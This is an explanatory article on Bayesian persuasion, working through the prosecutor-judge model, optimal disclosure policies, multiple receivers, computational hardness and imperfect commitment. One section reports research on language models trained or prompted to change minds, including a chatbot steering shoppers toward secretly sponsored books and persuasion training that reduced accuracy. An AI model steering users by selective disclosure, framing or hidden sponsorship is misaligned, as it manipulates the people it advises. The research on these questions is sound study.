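# Bayesian persuasion: how an agent can change minds without stating a falsehood, and whether that is manipulation

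## What it means to persuade by choosing information

Bayesian persuasion is the part of economic theory that studies how to influence a rational person only by choosing what she will learn, without paying her, threatening her or lying to her. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gave the theory its name and its standard example, a prosecutor facing a judge.

The judge must convict or acquit. She minds convicting an innocent defendant as much as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate: whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, what to ask an expert witness. The law requires him to report the full outcome honestly, and he does. The judge knows how he set up the investigation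 and that he did so to get a conviction.

If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits every defendant, because each is probably innocent. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30 percent of them. If he chooses the investigation that produces the most convictions, she convicts 60 percent.

Only thirty of every hundred defendants are guilty, but the judge convicts sixty, so she can work out that at least thirty of the people she convicts are innocent. She has made no error of reasoning, and the prosecutor has told her nothing false and hidden none of his findings. Yet he gets twice as many convictions as he would if his investigations always revealed whether the defendant was guilty.

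### Beliefs and Bayes' rule

The party who chooses what information comes out is the Sender, here the prosecutor. The party who gets the information and then acts is the Receiver, here the judge. The state of the world is whatever matters to the decision and is uncertain: guilty or innocent. The Receiver starts with a prior, her probability for each state before she hears anything (0.3 for guilt), and ends with a posterior, her probability after a message. A rational Receiver gets from one to the other by Bayes' rule. For a message $m$,

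$$P(\text{guilty}\mid m)=\frac{P(m\mid \text{guilty})\,P(\text{guilty})}{P(m\mid \text{guilty})\,P(\text{guilty})+P(m\mid \text{innocent})\,P(\text{innocent})}$$

In words: collect all the cases in which this message would have arrived, and ask what share of them are guilty.

Suppose a laboratory test comes back positive for 80 percent of the guilty and 20 percent of the innocent. Among 100 defendants, 24 of the 30 guilty and 14 of the 70 innocent test positive. A defendant who tests positive is therefore guilty with probability 24/38, about 63 percent, and the judge convicts. Of the 62 who test negative, 6 are guilty, about 10 percent, and she acquits them all. She convicts 38 defendants, 8 more than are guilty, even though nobody designed the test to favor the prosecutor.

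The prosecutor cannot raise the judge's suspicion on average. Her two posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, average 30 percent, which is where she began, so any result that raises her suspicion has to come with the possibility of a result that lowers it. But the two changes do not matter equally to the prosecutor. The judge already acquits at 30 percent, so lowering her suspicion to 10 percent does not change her verdict, while the result that raises it leads her to convict.

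The test is a simple case of a disclosure policy, a rule giving the probability of each message in each state of the world. Economists usually call such a rule a signal or an information structure. The Sender does not have to know the state. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, give the example of a doctor who cannot tell what condition a patient has but can choose a diagnostic test whose result depends on that condition.

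### Three kinds of communication

What the Sender can achieve depends heavily on what holds him to his word.

In cheap talk, the Sender can say anything without penalty, the Receiver can't check it, and it commits neither of them to anything. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model in 1982. A prosecutor who could just announce "guilty" would do so in every case, and the judge, expecting this, would ignore him and acquit everyone. Cheap talk conveys more when the two parties want nearly the same thing. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The Receiver is trying to guess it, and the Sender wants her guess to be slightly too high. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark for the honesty of AI systems that give advice, lists the most informative talk that the theory allows in this case. If the Sender wants the guess to be 0.01 too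 high, he can credibly tell her which of seven ranges contains the number. If he wants it to be 0.12 too high, he can credibly tell her only whether the number is below or above 0.26. She wouldn't believe a more precise claim, because she knows he would be tempted to exaggerate.

In verifiable disclosure, the Sender uses evidence such as receipts, contracts and laboratory reports, and may withhold facts but cannot state false ones. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Zhang, 2022) describes such messages as ones that "can be vague but can never be wrong". The freedom to withhold often doesn't help the Sender. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that a sceptical Receiver, who treats every silence as bad news, can remove an informed Sender's advantage. If the prosecutor knows whether each defendant is guilty and can prove guilt where it exists, the judge will infer innocence from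 a lack of proof and convict only the 30 percent of defendants who are guilty.

In disclosure under commitment, the prosecutor's original situation, the Sender fixes his disclosure policy before the facts are known and cannot depart from it afterwards. The Receiver knows the policy. Bergemann and Morris use this timing to distinguish the theory from cheap talk, where the Sender picks his message after he has learned the facts. The prosecutor is committed by law, and Kamenica and Gentzkow cite *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruling that obliges prosecutors to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. Outside the courtroom, a school may commit to a coarse grading scale, and a drug company must register the design of a trial before it enrols a patient.

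Commitment lets the prosecutor win convictions in 60 percent of cases, and Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication could win him more. The judge learns more than she would under cheap talk, which would teach her nothing, but less than she would from an informed prosecutor with verifiable evidence, from whom she would learn everything. Her verdicts are no more accurate than under cheap talk, because out of 100 defendants she acquits 30 guilty ones under cheap talk and convicts 30 innocent ones under commitment. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) puts all three kinds of communication into one model and tests both predictions about how much the judge learns in the laboratory. Subjects responded to commitment in the predicted directions, though not all of them by the predicted amounts.

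### Four things a seller can do

Those distinctions concern the rules of the exchange, but what the Sender does within the rules also matters. A used car sale shows the main possibilities. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2016) asked people to imagine selling a car that had failed to start twice in the past year and had needed a mechanic both times. The car also drives very smoothly, and last week it started without trouble at −5 degrees Fahrenheit. A buyer asks whether it has ever had problems.

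The seller can lie by saying "This car has never had problems" when he believes it has. A lie is a message whose accepted meaning the Sender believes to be false. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, deliberately leaves the speaker's intentions and the listener's reaction out of this definition. Others require an intention to deceive, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, no definition is universally accepted. Sobel's narrower version is practical because one can apply it to a transcript knowing what the speaker believed, without knowing what the listener thought.

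A car seller can disclose selectively, revealing some relevant facts and withholding others to sway the buyer. He mentions the smooth ride but not the two breakdowns. If the buyer remarks that the car seems never to have given trouble and then moves on, the seller doesn't correct the mistake.

The seller can answer the question with a misleading truth, a true statement chosen because it will leave the buyer with a false or less accurate belief. He might say that "just last week it started up with no problems" at −5 degrees, which is true, but the buyer will probably conclude that the car always starts. Psychologists call this paltering. It overlaps with selective disclosure, since the seller leaves out the breakdowns either way, but a seller can be selective without misleading anyone. A buyer who knows how sellers talk may notice that this one praises the ride and says nothing about reliability,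 and lower their opinion of the car accordingly. Similarly, the judge knows what kind of investigation she is hearing about and allows for it.

Finally, the seller can frame the facts, which means influencing how the buyer interprets them without changing which facts she knows. Say she has already seen both of the mechanic's bills, and the seller points out that the car started on 363 days out of 365. She already had that information, but she may well be willing to pay a different price after hearing "363 good days" than after hearing "two breakdowns in a year". Unlike real buyers, a Receiver who follows Bayes' rule exactly would not react to the rewording, so the basic theory does not account for framing.

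### Where the theory came from

The mathematics of Bayesian persuasion is older than the name. It began with work on disarmament, in a series of reports that Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and their collaborator Richard Stearns wrote for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency between 1966 and 1968. The reports were often cited even though they were hard to obtain. Sylvain Sorin, a game theorist who reviewed them when they were published as a book in 1995, recalls in *Reviews and Comments* that he got copies of three of them only because a colleague happened to have them.

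Aumann and Maschler studied two players who play the same game repeatedly, where only one of them knows which game it is. Whenever the informed player acts on what he knows, his moves reveal it, so he has to decide how much to reveal. Their answer rests on what Sorin calls the splitting lemma. By choosing his moves at random in the right proportions, the informed player can produce any pattern of beliefs in his opponent that averages out to the opponent's starting belief. Revealing part of what he knows can then serve him better than revealing all or none of it. Kamenica and Gentzkow acknowledge that their formal methods are very similar.

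Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo brought the idea into economics in a different form. Their 2007 paper, *Influence through ignorance*, looks at a leader who has no secrets. Everything he finds out becomes public at once, and his only power is to decide when to stop looking. Their 2005 working paper, *A Theory of Influence*, gives examples. A committee chair keeps the discussion going while it is drifting away from her preferred candidate and calls the vote once it has swung back. A newspaper shapes opinion about a foreign country by keeping its reporters there or bringing them home, and prints nothing false. Brocas and Carrillo also noticed that people can draw conclusions from someone's silence when he is concealing what he knows, but not when he has declined to find out, because then he knows no more than they do.

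In Brocas and Carrillo's model, the leader could only stop or continue a stream of simple signals. Kamenica and Gentzkow let the Sender choose any disclosure policy, with any number of states and actions, and worked out when persuasion benefits the Sender and what the best policy looks like. The field grew quickly after that. Economists speak of "information design" when there are several Receivers who also respond to one another. Bergemann and Morris take the term from Ina Taneva's 2015 work.

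### Persuaders that someone trains

A prosecutor's preference for convictions comes from his job. A developer can give a conversational AI system a similar preference by expressing it as a number and training the system to increase that number.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) uses Kamenica and Gentzkow's model as a template for persuasion between two language models. One plays the Sender. The other, which stays fixed, plays the Receiver and states how far it agrees with a claim. The Sender's reward is its payoff from the Receiver's final stance, minus the payoff it could have expected from saying nothing. The payoff rises as the stance moves toward the target, whether or not the claim is true, just as the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example gains from a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty.

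Other researchers have measured changes in belief more finely. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, asked a simulated listener three yes-or-no questions after every turn, including whether it felt more open to the proposal than before. They reward the persuader for any shift toward yes and add a final reward that ranges from +3 if the listener accepts to −3 if it refuses, adjusted by another model's score for strategy. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, worked with real people. They trained a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, generated at least twelve replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest prediction. Across their experiments, the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate.

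These systems also control which facts come up. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had people choose an e-book from a large catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. Of those using a search engine that ranked sponsored titles near the top, 22.4 percent picked one, compared with 61.2 percent of those using a chatbot instructed to steer them toward sponsored titles. The steering came from a prompt, as nobody had trained the models for the task. Salvi and colleagues worry that the same model both answers a shopper's question and selects what to highlight and how to frame it.

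The law stops the prosecutor from lying and holds him to the investigation he chose, but a language model giving advice isn't constrained in this way. It has usually seen the relevant facts before it answers, and, as *Truthful AI Advisors* points out, it cannot bind itself to a disclosure policy that outsiders can verify. If it avoids false statements, it must do so for another reason, perhaps because the developer added a penalty or because listeners catch lies and stop believing it. Whether an agent rewarded for changing minds settles on selective disclosure and framing instead of lying is therefore an open and partly empirical question. If it does, it is also an open question whether that is still manipulation.

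## Finding the Sender's best disclosure policy

The prosecutor's 60 percent comes from a short calculation that works for any Sender who can commit to a policy. He has infinitely many investigations to choose from, so he can't compare them all. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's method, he first considers what the judge might come to believe, then chooses the mix of beliefs that suits him best and finds an investigation that produces it.

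1. List the states of the world, the Receiver's possible actions, and what each action is worth to both parties in each state.
2. For every belief the Receiver could hold, find the action she would take and the payoff the Sender would expect from it. Plot his payoff against her belief.
3. Draw the concave closure of that plot, which is the lowest concave curve lying on or above it.
4. Read the height of the concave closure at the prior. This is the most that any disclosure policy can earn the Sender.
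5. Find the points of the original plot that hold the closure up at the prior. These are the posteriors to aim for, and a formula turns them into a disclosure policy.

### The prosecutor's case worked through

The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, and the prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal. The judge convicts when $\mu$, the probability she assigns to guilt, is at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5, both verdicts give her the same expected payoff, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then chooses the one the Sender prefers.

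The prosecutor's payoff is therefore 0 at every belief below 0.5 and 1 from there upwards. On paper it is a single step. To find the concave closure, imagine a string pulled tight over the top of the step. It runs straight from the bottom left corner to the edge of the step, then lies flat along the top:

$$V(\mu)=\begin{cases}2\mu & \text{if } \mu\le 0.5\\ 1 & \text{if } \mu>0.5\end{cases}$$

At the prior of 0.3 its height is 0.6, which is the prosecutor's 60 percent.

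At that point the string hangs clear of the step. It touches the step at 0 on one side and at 0.5 on the other, so the prosecutor wants the judge to end up either certain of innocence or exactly on the fence. The two beliefs have to average 0.3, and that fixes how often each must occur:

$$0.4\times 0+0.6\times 0.5=0.3$$

It remains to find the investigation. Write $\mu_0(\omega)$ for the prior probability of state $\omega$, $\tau(m)$ for the overall probability of message $m$, and $\mu_m(\omega)$ for the judge's posterior after hearing it. The policy should send message $m$ in state $\omega$ with probability

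$$\pi(m\mid\omega)=\frac{\mu_m(\omega)\,\tau(m)}{\mu_0(\omega)}$$

The investigation returns "guilty" with probability $0.5\times0.6/0.3=1$ when the defendant is guilty and $0.5\times0.6/0.7=3/7$ when he is innocent. Otherwise it returns "innocent".

When there are two states and the Receiver acts once her belief reaches a threshold, the highest probability of action the Sender can achieve is the prior divided by the threshold, provided the prior is below the threshold. Here that is 0.3/0.5, or 60 percent. If the judge required 90 percent certainty to convict, the prosecutor could win at most 0.3/0.9, or 33 percent of cases, only slightly more than the 30 percent he gets by revealing everything. If 40 percent of defendants were guilty, the original judge would convict 80 percent of all defendants. A prosecutor who doesn't trust the judge to convict when she is indifferent can aim for a belief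 of 0.51 and still win 58.8 percent of cases.

### Why the average is the only constraint

The procedure rests on the claim that the Sender can produce any mix of posterior beliefs that averages to the prior when each posterior is weighted by how often it occurs. Economists call such a mix Bayes-plausible.

The judge's beliefs after the laboratory test had this property, and so do the beliefs that any other disclosure policy produces. The probability that the state is $\omega$ and the message is $m$ can be written in two ways:

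$$\tau(m)\,\mu_m(\omega)=\pi(m\mid\omega)\,\mu_0(\omega)$$

When we sum both sides over all the messages, the left side becomes the average posterior. The right side becomes the prior, because the message probabilities for a given state sum to one.

The converse takes a little more work. Start from any Bayes-plausible mix of posteriors and define $\pi(m\mid\omega)$ by the formula that gave the prosecutor his investigation. None of these numbers is negative. For a given state they sum to one across the messages, because the sum of $\tau(m)\mu_m(\omega)$ is the average posterior, which by assumption equals $\mu_0(\omega)$. They therefore make up a genuine disclosure policy. Under that policy, message $m$ arrives with probability

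$$\sum_\omega \pi(m\mid\omega)\,\mu_0(\omega)=\tau(m)\sum_\omega\mu_m(\omega)=\tau(m)$$

and a Receiver who hears it and applies Bayes' rule arrives at $\pi(m\mid\omega)\mu_0(\omega)/\tau(m)$, which is $\mu_m(\omega)$, the posterior the Sender wanted. Bayes' rule puts no other limit on him. A prosecutor could leave the judge at 0.1, 0.25 or 0.9 if he had a reason to, provided that the frequencies balance.

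The height of the concave closure at the prior is the highest expected payoff the Sender can get. Suppose he splits the prior into two posteriors. His expected payoff is the weighted average of the plot's heights at those two beliefs, which is the height at the prior of the straight line joining the two points. Choosing a policy therefore means choosing which points to join, and the best choice gives a line that reaches the closure at the prior.

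A Sender who has guessed a policy can check that it is optimal without drawing the closure. Dworczak and Kolotilin (2019) do this in *The Persuasion Duality* with a straight line that never falls below the payoff plot. Because the line is straight, its average height over any Bayes-plausible mix of beliefs equals its height at the prior, so no policy can earn more than that. For the prosecutor, the line $2\mu$ works. Its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6, which is what his policy earns, so his policy is optimal.

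Dworczak and Kolotilin interpret the heights of the line at its two ends as prices. In the prosecutor's case, the price of a guilty defendant is two convictions, because each one allows the prosecutor to convict an innocent defendant as well. The price of an innocent defendant is zero, because the prosecutor already has more of them than he can convict.

### Recommending an action is enough

The prosecutor's best investigation has two messages, one for each verdict. A Sender never needs more messages than the Receiver has actions. Suppose a forensic laboratory reports its results in five grades, and the judge convicts on the top three. The laboratory could replace those three grades with the single message "convict". The judge's belief after hearing that message would be a weighted average of her beliefs under the three separate grades. Convicting was her best choice at each of those beliefs,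 and since her expected payoff is linear in her probabilities, it is still her best choice at their average, so she convicts the same defendants.

So the Sender can restrict himself to recommendations that the Receiver is willing to follow. After merging the messages, he may find that he is using stronger evidence than he needs. If the top grade left the judge 95 percent sure of guilt, then "convict" leaves her above the 50 percent she needs to convict, and he can recommend convicting a few more innocent defendants.

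The argument holds only if the Receiver always takes the best action available. In *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response*, Yang and Zhang (2024) let her take any action that is close to best, and recommendations are then no longer enough. Merging two messages can make a compromise action close enough to best for her to take, even if she would have rejected it after either message alone.

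With an exact Receiver, recommendations give a second route to the answer. Let $x$ be the probability that the prosecutor's investigation recommends conviction for a guilty defendant, and $y$ the probability that it does so for an innocent one. He wants to

$$\text{maximize } 0.3x+0.7y \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0.3x\ge 0.7y$$

with $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1. The constraint is the judge's condition for obeying a recommendation to convict: at least half of the people she hears it about must be guilty. (She must also be willing to acquit when told to, but that condition holds automatically here.) Setting $x=1$ loosens the constraint as far as possible, and then $y$ can rise to 3/7. This is a linear program, the maximization of a linear quantity under linear constraints, and it gives the same policy as the string.

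### When to reveal everything and when to reveal nothing

The shape of the payoff plot sometimes determines the best policy. If the plot is concave, like a hill, a line joining any two of its points runs below it. Splitting the Receiver's belief then lowers the Sender's average payoff, so he should disclose nothing. If the plot is convex, like a valley, these lines run above it and the widest splits give him the highest average payoff. He should then disclose everything, which leaves her certain every time.

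Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate both with a lobbying group that decides what study to commission for a politician. Policy is a number between 0 and 1. The state of the world is the policy that would be best for the public, and the politician, who wants exactly that, adopts her best estimate of it. The group's own ideal policy is a weighted average of the publicly best policy, with weight $\alpha$, and some fixed target above 1. It loses the square of the distance between its ideal and what the politician does. After removing the terms whose average no study can change, its payoff is

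$$(2\alpha-1)\times(\text{the politician's estimate})^2$$

If $\alpha$ is above one half, this is convex and the group should pay for a study that reveals everything. If $\alpha$ is below one half, it should pay for no study. A group with a more extreme fixed target is less happy with whatever the politician does, but a study can't change that, so the target drops out of the formula and doesn't affect which study the group should buy.

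Real industry-funded research tends to favour the industry, whereas the lobbyist in the model funds either a fully informative study or none at all. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that where slanted studies do benefit lobbyists, the audience may not be fully rational, the lobbyists may be unable to stop themselves from distorting the results afterwards, or their payoffs may have a different shape. The prosecutor's payoff, for example, is a step, which is neither concave nor convex, and his best policy is partial disclosure.

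Full disclosure is always best when the payoff is convex, and it can be best even when the payoff isn't. Dworczak and Kolotilin derive the exact condition. With two states, the payoff plot must never rise above the straight line joining its two ends. The prosecutor's payoff fails this condition at a belief of 0.5, where the payoff is 1 and the line is at 0.5.

Persuasion is worth attempting only if the Sender could discover something he would want to share. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is also enough whenever the Receiver strictly prefers the action she would take without more information. The prosecutor's case meets both conditions, since he would share proof of guilt and the judge strictly prefers to acquit when the probability of guilt is 0.3. When the Receiver has a finite list of actions, she is almost never exactly undecided at the start, so a Sender with anything to share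 can nearly always gain. The gain may be tiny, however, if the list is long.

Even when there are too many states to plot, under the best policy a Receiver who takes the action the Sender likes least is certain that it is the right one. For example, the prosecutor's policy never leads the judge to acquit a guilty defendant. If it did, the prosecutor could move that defendant into the "guilty" group, which would add a conviction and make the "guilty" message more convincing. The judge therefore knows that a defendant is innocent whenever she acquits. When there are more than two states, the Receiver may not know the exact state, but she knows that no other action would be better in any state that is still possible.

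When the Receiver takes an action the Sender prefers, she is usually indifferent between it and another action. If the judge were 60 percent sure when she convicted, the prosecutor could get more convictions by adding innocent defendants until she was only 50 percent sure. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove this indifference for any posterior that leaves every state possible, except in coincidental cases where the Sender is himself indifferent about the change. Because the judge is indifferent when she convicts, the prosecutor's investigation leaves her verdicts no more accurate than if she had heard nothing.

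### A sales assistant

A shop assistant sells a product that suits 40 percent of the customers who ask about it. A customer who buys it gains 1 if it suits her and loses 4 if it doesn't, so she buys only if she is at least 80 percent confident that it suits her. The assistant can tell from a few questions whether it does. He wants the sale either way, and customers know how he decides what to recommend.

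If he says nothing, nobody buys, because 40 percent is well short of 80. If he always tells the truth, 40 percent buy. To see whether he can do better, plot his payoff. It is 0 below a belief of 0.8 and 1 from there on. The string runs from the corner up to the step with a slope of 1/0.8, and its height at 0.4 is 0.5. He can sell to half of his customers. The string touches the step at 0 and 0.8, each of which must occur half of the time, since $0.5\times0+0.5\times0.8=0.4$. The formula then gives

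$$\pi(\text{recommend}\mid\text{suited})=\frac{0.8\times0.5}{0.4}=1,\qquad \pi(\text{recommend}\mid\text{unsuited})=\frac{0.2\times0.5}{0.6}=\frac16$$

Of every 100 customers, he recommends the product to the 40 it suits and to 10 of the 60 it doesn't. All 50 buy because the product suits 40 of them, which is exactly the 80 percent they require. He truthfully tells the other 50 that it isn't for them.

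The assistant gains much less than the prosecutor, who doubled his convictions. With a threshold of one half, the prosecutor can get one innocent defendant convicted for each guilty one, but with a threshold of 0.8, the assistant can sell to only one unsuited customer for every four suited ones. If he recommended the product to 11 unsuited customers instead of 10, a recommendation would mean only a 78 percent chance of a good fit, and his sales would drop from 50 to zero.

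Less cautious customers would have interests closer to his, since they would want to buy in more cases, but they would learn less from his advice. If they bought at 50 percent confidence, he could sell to 80 of them by recommending the product to two thirds of those it doesn't suit. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that, in general, bringing the two parties' preferences closer together can make the best policy either more or less informative.

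In their own version of the example, a car salesman frankly tells some kinds of buyer not to buy a given car, which makes the others more willing to pay for it. The fit between buyer and product comes in degrees in this version. Suppose it is a number from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, and a customer buys if she expects it to be at least 0.7. Under full disclosure, 30 percent of customers buy. The best policy is to recommend the product to everyone whose fit is above 0.4. Their average fit is 0.7, so all of them buy, which is 60 percent of customers.

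Kamenica and Gentzkow show that plotting the Sender's payoff against the expected state is enough to tell whether persuasion can help at all, but gives only an upper limit on how much. If we plot the salesman's payoff against the expected fit and read off the closure as before, we get 0.5/0.7, or 71 percent. This is too high, because he could reach it only if everyone who doesn't buy had a fit of exactly zero, and hardly anyone does.

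### More than one Receiver

A Sender with several Receivers can sometimes use the same method. If he cares about each Receiver's action separately, and none of them cares what the others do, he can treat them one at a time. If they all hear the same public message, he again has only one belief to plot. The method fails when he can talk to them privately and they care about one another's actions. A bidder in an auction, for example, acts on what she thinks the other bidders have heard as well as on what she believes about the item, so her belief about the item doesn't determine her bid by itself.

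With several Receivers, the Sender can still work by recommending actions. Bergemann and Morris define a Bayes correlated equilibrium as a rule that gives the probability of each combination of recommended actions, depending on the state and what the Receivers already know. Under this rule, no Receiver can raise her expected payoff by disobeying, given her own recommendation and what she knew before. A Sender can bring about exactly the outcomes these rules describe, provided that he can also choose which equilibrium the Receivers play and base his recommendations on what they already know. The obedience conditions are linear in the probabilities, so he can still find his best rule by solving a linear program.

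The more the Receivers already know, the fewer such rules there are. *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) recasts the prosecutor as a bank regulator who wants to keep a depositor from withdrawing her money. The bank is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. If she leaves her money in, she gains 0.9 if the bank is solvent and loses 1 if it is insolvent. If she knows nothing else, the regulator can limit withdrawals to 10 percent of the cases in which the bank is insolvent. If she has her own source that is right 70 percent of the time, the minimum rises to 43 percent by the paper's formula, even if the regulator knows what the source told her.

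Whether to speak publicly or privately depends on how the Receivers affect each other. In another example from Bergemann and Morris, a government wants two firms to invest. Good and bad times are equally likely, and each firm gains 0.55 by investing in good times and loses 1 by investing in bad times. If investing together earns each firm an extra 0.05, the government should make one public recommendation, and both firms will invest in 63 percent of bad times. If investing together costs each firm 0.05, the government should advise them privately, so that exactly one invests whenever times are bad.

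Private messages can be very powerful, but they help the Sender less when some Receivers can see what others are told. *Designing Information in a Forest* (Zabarnyi, 2026) considers three Receivers and a Sender who needs any two of them to act. The state is equally likely to be good or bad. One Receiver will act if he believes the state is good with probability at least 1/2, so he needs no persuading, while the other two require 2/3. With private messages the Sender succeeds every time. In the good state he recommends action to both of the demanding Receivers, and in the bad state to one of them, chosen by a coin toss. Each demanding Receiver who gets a recommendation correctly thinks the state is good with probability 2/3. But if the undemanding Receiver sees all the messages, and one of the other two can also read the other's messages, the Sender's success rate falls to 3/4. If the undemanding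 Receiver sees all the messages and the other two see only their own, it is 5/6.

### How hard the calculation gets

The prosecutor's linear program is small enough to solve by hand. In general, though, the program has an unknown for every pair of state and action, and the number of states grows quickly. If a broker advises on 20 stocks, each of which might be a low, moderate or high performer, there are about 3.5 billion states.

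*Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) starts with the example of a broker advising an investor on which of two stocks to buy. Each stock is equally likely to be low, moderate or high. A low stock returns nothing in the short term, a moderate one slightly more than 1, and a high one 2. Only moderate stocks return anything in the long term, and they return 1. The investor cares about the short-term return, while the broker cares about the long-term return. If he tells her everything, she buys a high stock whenever there is one, and her expected long-term return is 1/3. It is also 1/3 if he tells her nothing. His best policy is to recommend the moderate stock when there is exactly one and otherwise to pick a stock at random. She follows the recommendation because the recommended stock has very slightly better short-term prospects than the other, and her expected long-term return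 rises to 5/9.

With many options, the difficulty of finding the best policy depends on how similar they are. If their payoffs are independent draws from the same distribution, Dughmi and Xu can find the exact best policy in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They also give a much simpler policy that labels each option "high" or "low" without looking at the others. As long as payoffs aren't negative, it gives the Sender at least $1-1/e$, or about 63 percent, of the maximum. Several colluding Senders could carry it out without consulting one another, even if each knew about only one option.

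If the options are independent but differ from one another, even calculating the Sender's expected payoff from the best policy is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logical puzzle, for which nobody knows a fast general method. This result is about the worst case, and Dughmi and Xu leave open whether a Sender could produce the right recommendation for each state as it comes up without computing the whole policy.

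A Sender may also not know the prior exactly and have to estimate it from past cases. A small error can then make his policy fail. Suppose the prosecutor designs his investigation for 30 percent guilt when the true figure, which the judge knows, is 29 percent. The message "guilty" then leaves her only 48.8 percent sure of guilt, so she acquits everyone. Dughmi and Xu give a fast method that draws sample cases and solves the linear program on them. It comes as close as the Sender likes to the best payoff, but the Receiver must be willing to follow advice that is very slightly worse than her best option. They prove that no fixed number of samples can guarantee, for every prior, both a near-best payoff for the Sender and advice that is exactly optimal for the Receiver.

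With many Receivers, private messages are often both more effective than a public announcement and easier to compute. Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities*, study Receivers who each choose between two actions and don't affect one another. If the Sender can message each one privately, he can find the best policy efficiently when only the number of people persuaded matters to him, or when each additional person persuaded is worth more to him than the last. When each additional person is worth less, he can efficiently guarantee almost 63 percent of the maximum. If he must make one public announcement, guaranteeing any fixed fraction of the maximum is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. This is true even when his payoff is just the sum of the values of the people persuaded.

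Zabarnyi studies the organizations in between, where managers see whatever their subordinates see. When only the number of people persuaded matters, the best policy can still be computed efficiently if nobody reports to two separate bosses. But when each additional person persuaded is worth more than the last, a case that was easy with private messages, the best policy is hard to approximate arbitrarily well, even in chains of just three people.

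## Checking whether the Sender is really committed

The prosecutor wins 60 percent of cases only because he also reports the results that hurt him. Under his best policy, the investigation clears 40 of every 100 defendants, and he reports all 40 results truthfully. If he could alter the reports, he would change all 40 to "guilty". His reports would then be cheap talk, and his conviction rate would fall to zero. Much less tampering would have the same effect, because a "guilty" report under his best policy leaves the judge exactly undecided. If she expected him to alter even one report in every hundred cases, only 30 of the 61 defendants reported as "guilty" would be guilty, or 49 percent, and she would acquit them all.

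Commitment involves more than a duty to report honestly. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, separate it into three assumptions: the Receiver knows what information the Sender gathers, the Sender discloses all of it, and the Sender can't fabricate or misreport it. Economists have weakened each of these assumptions, and the prosecutor's 60 percent is more robust than the example of the altered reports suggests.

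### When someone may have altered the report

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies a Sender whose commitment holds only some of the time. He publicly announces how an institution will produce its report. With probability $c$, the institution does as announced. Otherwise, he learns the truth and sends whatever message he likes. The Receiver knows $c$ but can't tell whether the report she receives was produced as announced or chosen by the Sender.

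Suppose the prosecutor relies on a forensic laboratory that resists his pressure with probability $c$. When it gives in, it reports "guilty". When it resists, it reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for a fraction $y$ of the innocent ones. An innocent defendant therefore gets a "guilty" report with probability $(1-c)+cy$, and the judge will convict on such reports only if at least half of the people they describe are guilty:

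$$0.3\ \ge\ 0.7\,[(1-c)+cy]\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad (1-c)+cy\ \le\ \tfrac{3}{7}$$

The prosecutor wants the left side to be as large as the judge will tolerate, which is 3/7. He then wins a conviction with probability $0.3+0.7\times 3/7$, his usual 60 percent. If the laboratory sometimes gives in, he can compensate by announcing a more honest procedure, with a lower $y$, until $y$ reaches zero. At that point $1-c=3/7$, so the lowest value of $c$ that still gets him 60 percent is 4/7, about 57 percent.

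| Probability that the laboratory resists | Innocent defendants it reports as "guilty" when it resists | Judge's belief after "guilty" | Convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/7 | 50% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 2/7 | 50% | 60% |
| 4/7 | 0 | 50% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 46% | 0% |

If the laboratory holds firm with probability below 4/7, no other set of messages would help the prosecutor. Whenever the laboratory gives in, the prosecutor will send whichever message leads to a conviction. If the laboratory gives in half the time, that message will be sent for at least 35 innocent defendants in every hundred, but at most 30 guilty ones.

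The threshold has a simple interpretation. Under full commitment the prosecutor clears four of every seven innocent defendants, and 4/7 is also how reliable his laboratory has to be. The shop assistant who tells five out of six unsuited customers not to buy would need a commitment that holds at least five times in six. In general, with a prior $\mu_0$ and a Receiver who acts at a belief of $p$, the Sender needs

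$$c\ \ge\ \frac{p-\mu_0}{p\,(1-\mu_0)}$$

so a more demanding Receiver requires a more reliable institution. A judge who wanted 90 percent certainty would require a laboratory that resisted 95 percent of the time.

A small doubt about the laboratory therefore does not hurt the prosecutor, provided he allows for it. But if the laboratory resists 90 percent of the time and he still announces the original 3/7, the judge is only 47 percent sure and acquits. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that a Sender who adjusts his policy is almost always safe from small imperfections in commitment. They also prove that a sudden collapse occurs for some prior and some level of reliability, unless the Sender would get his favorite action in every state even if the Receiver knew the truth.

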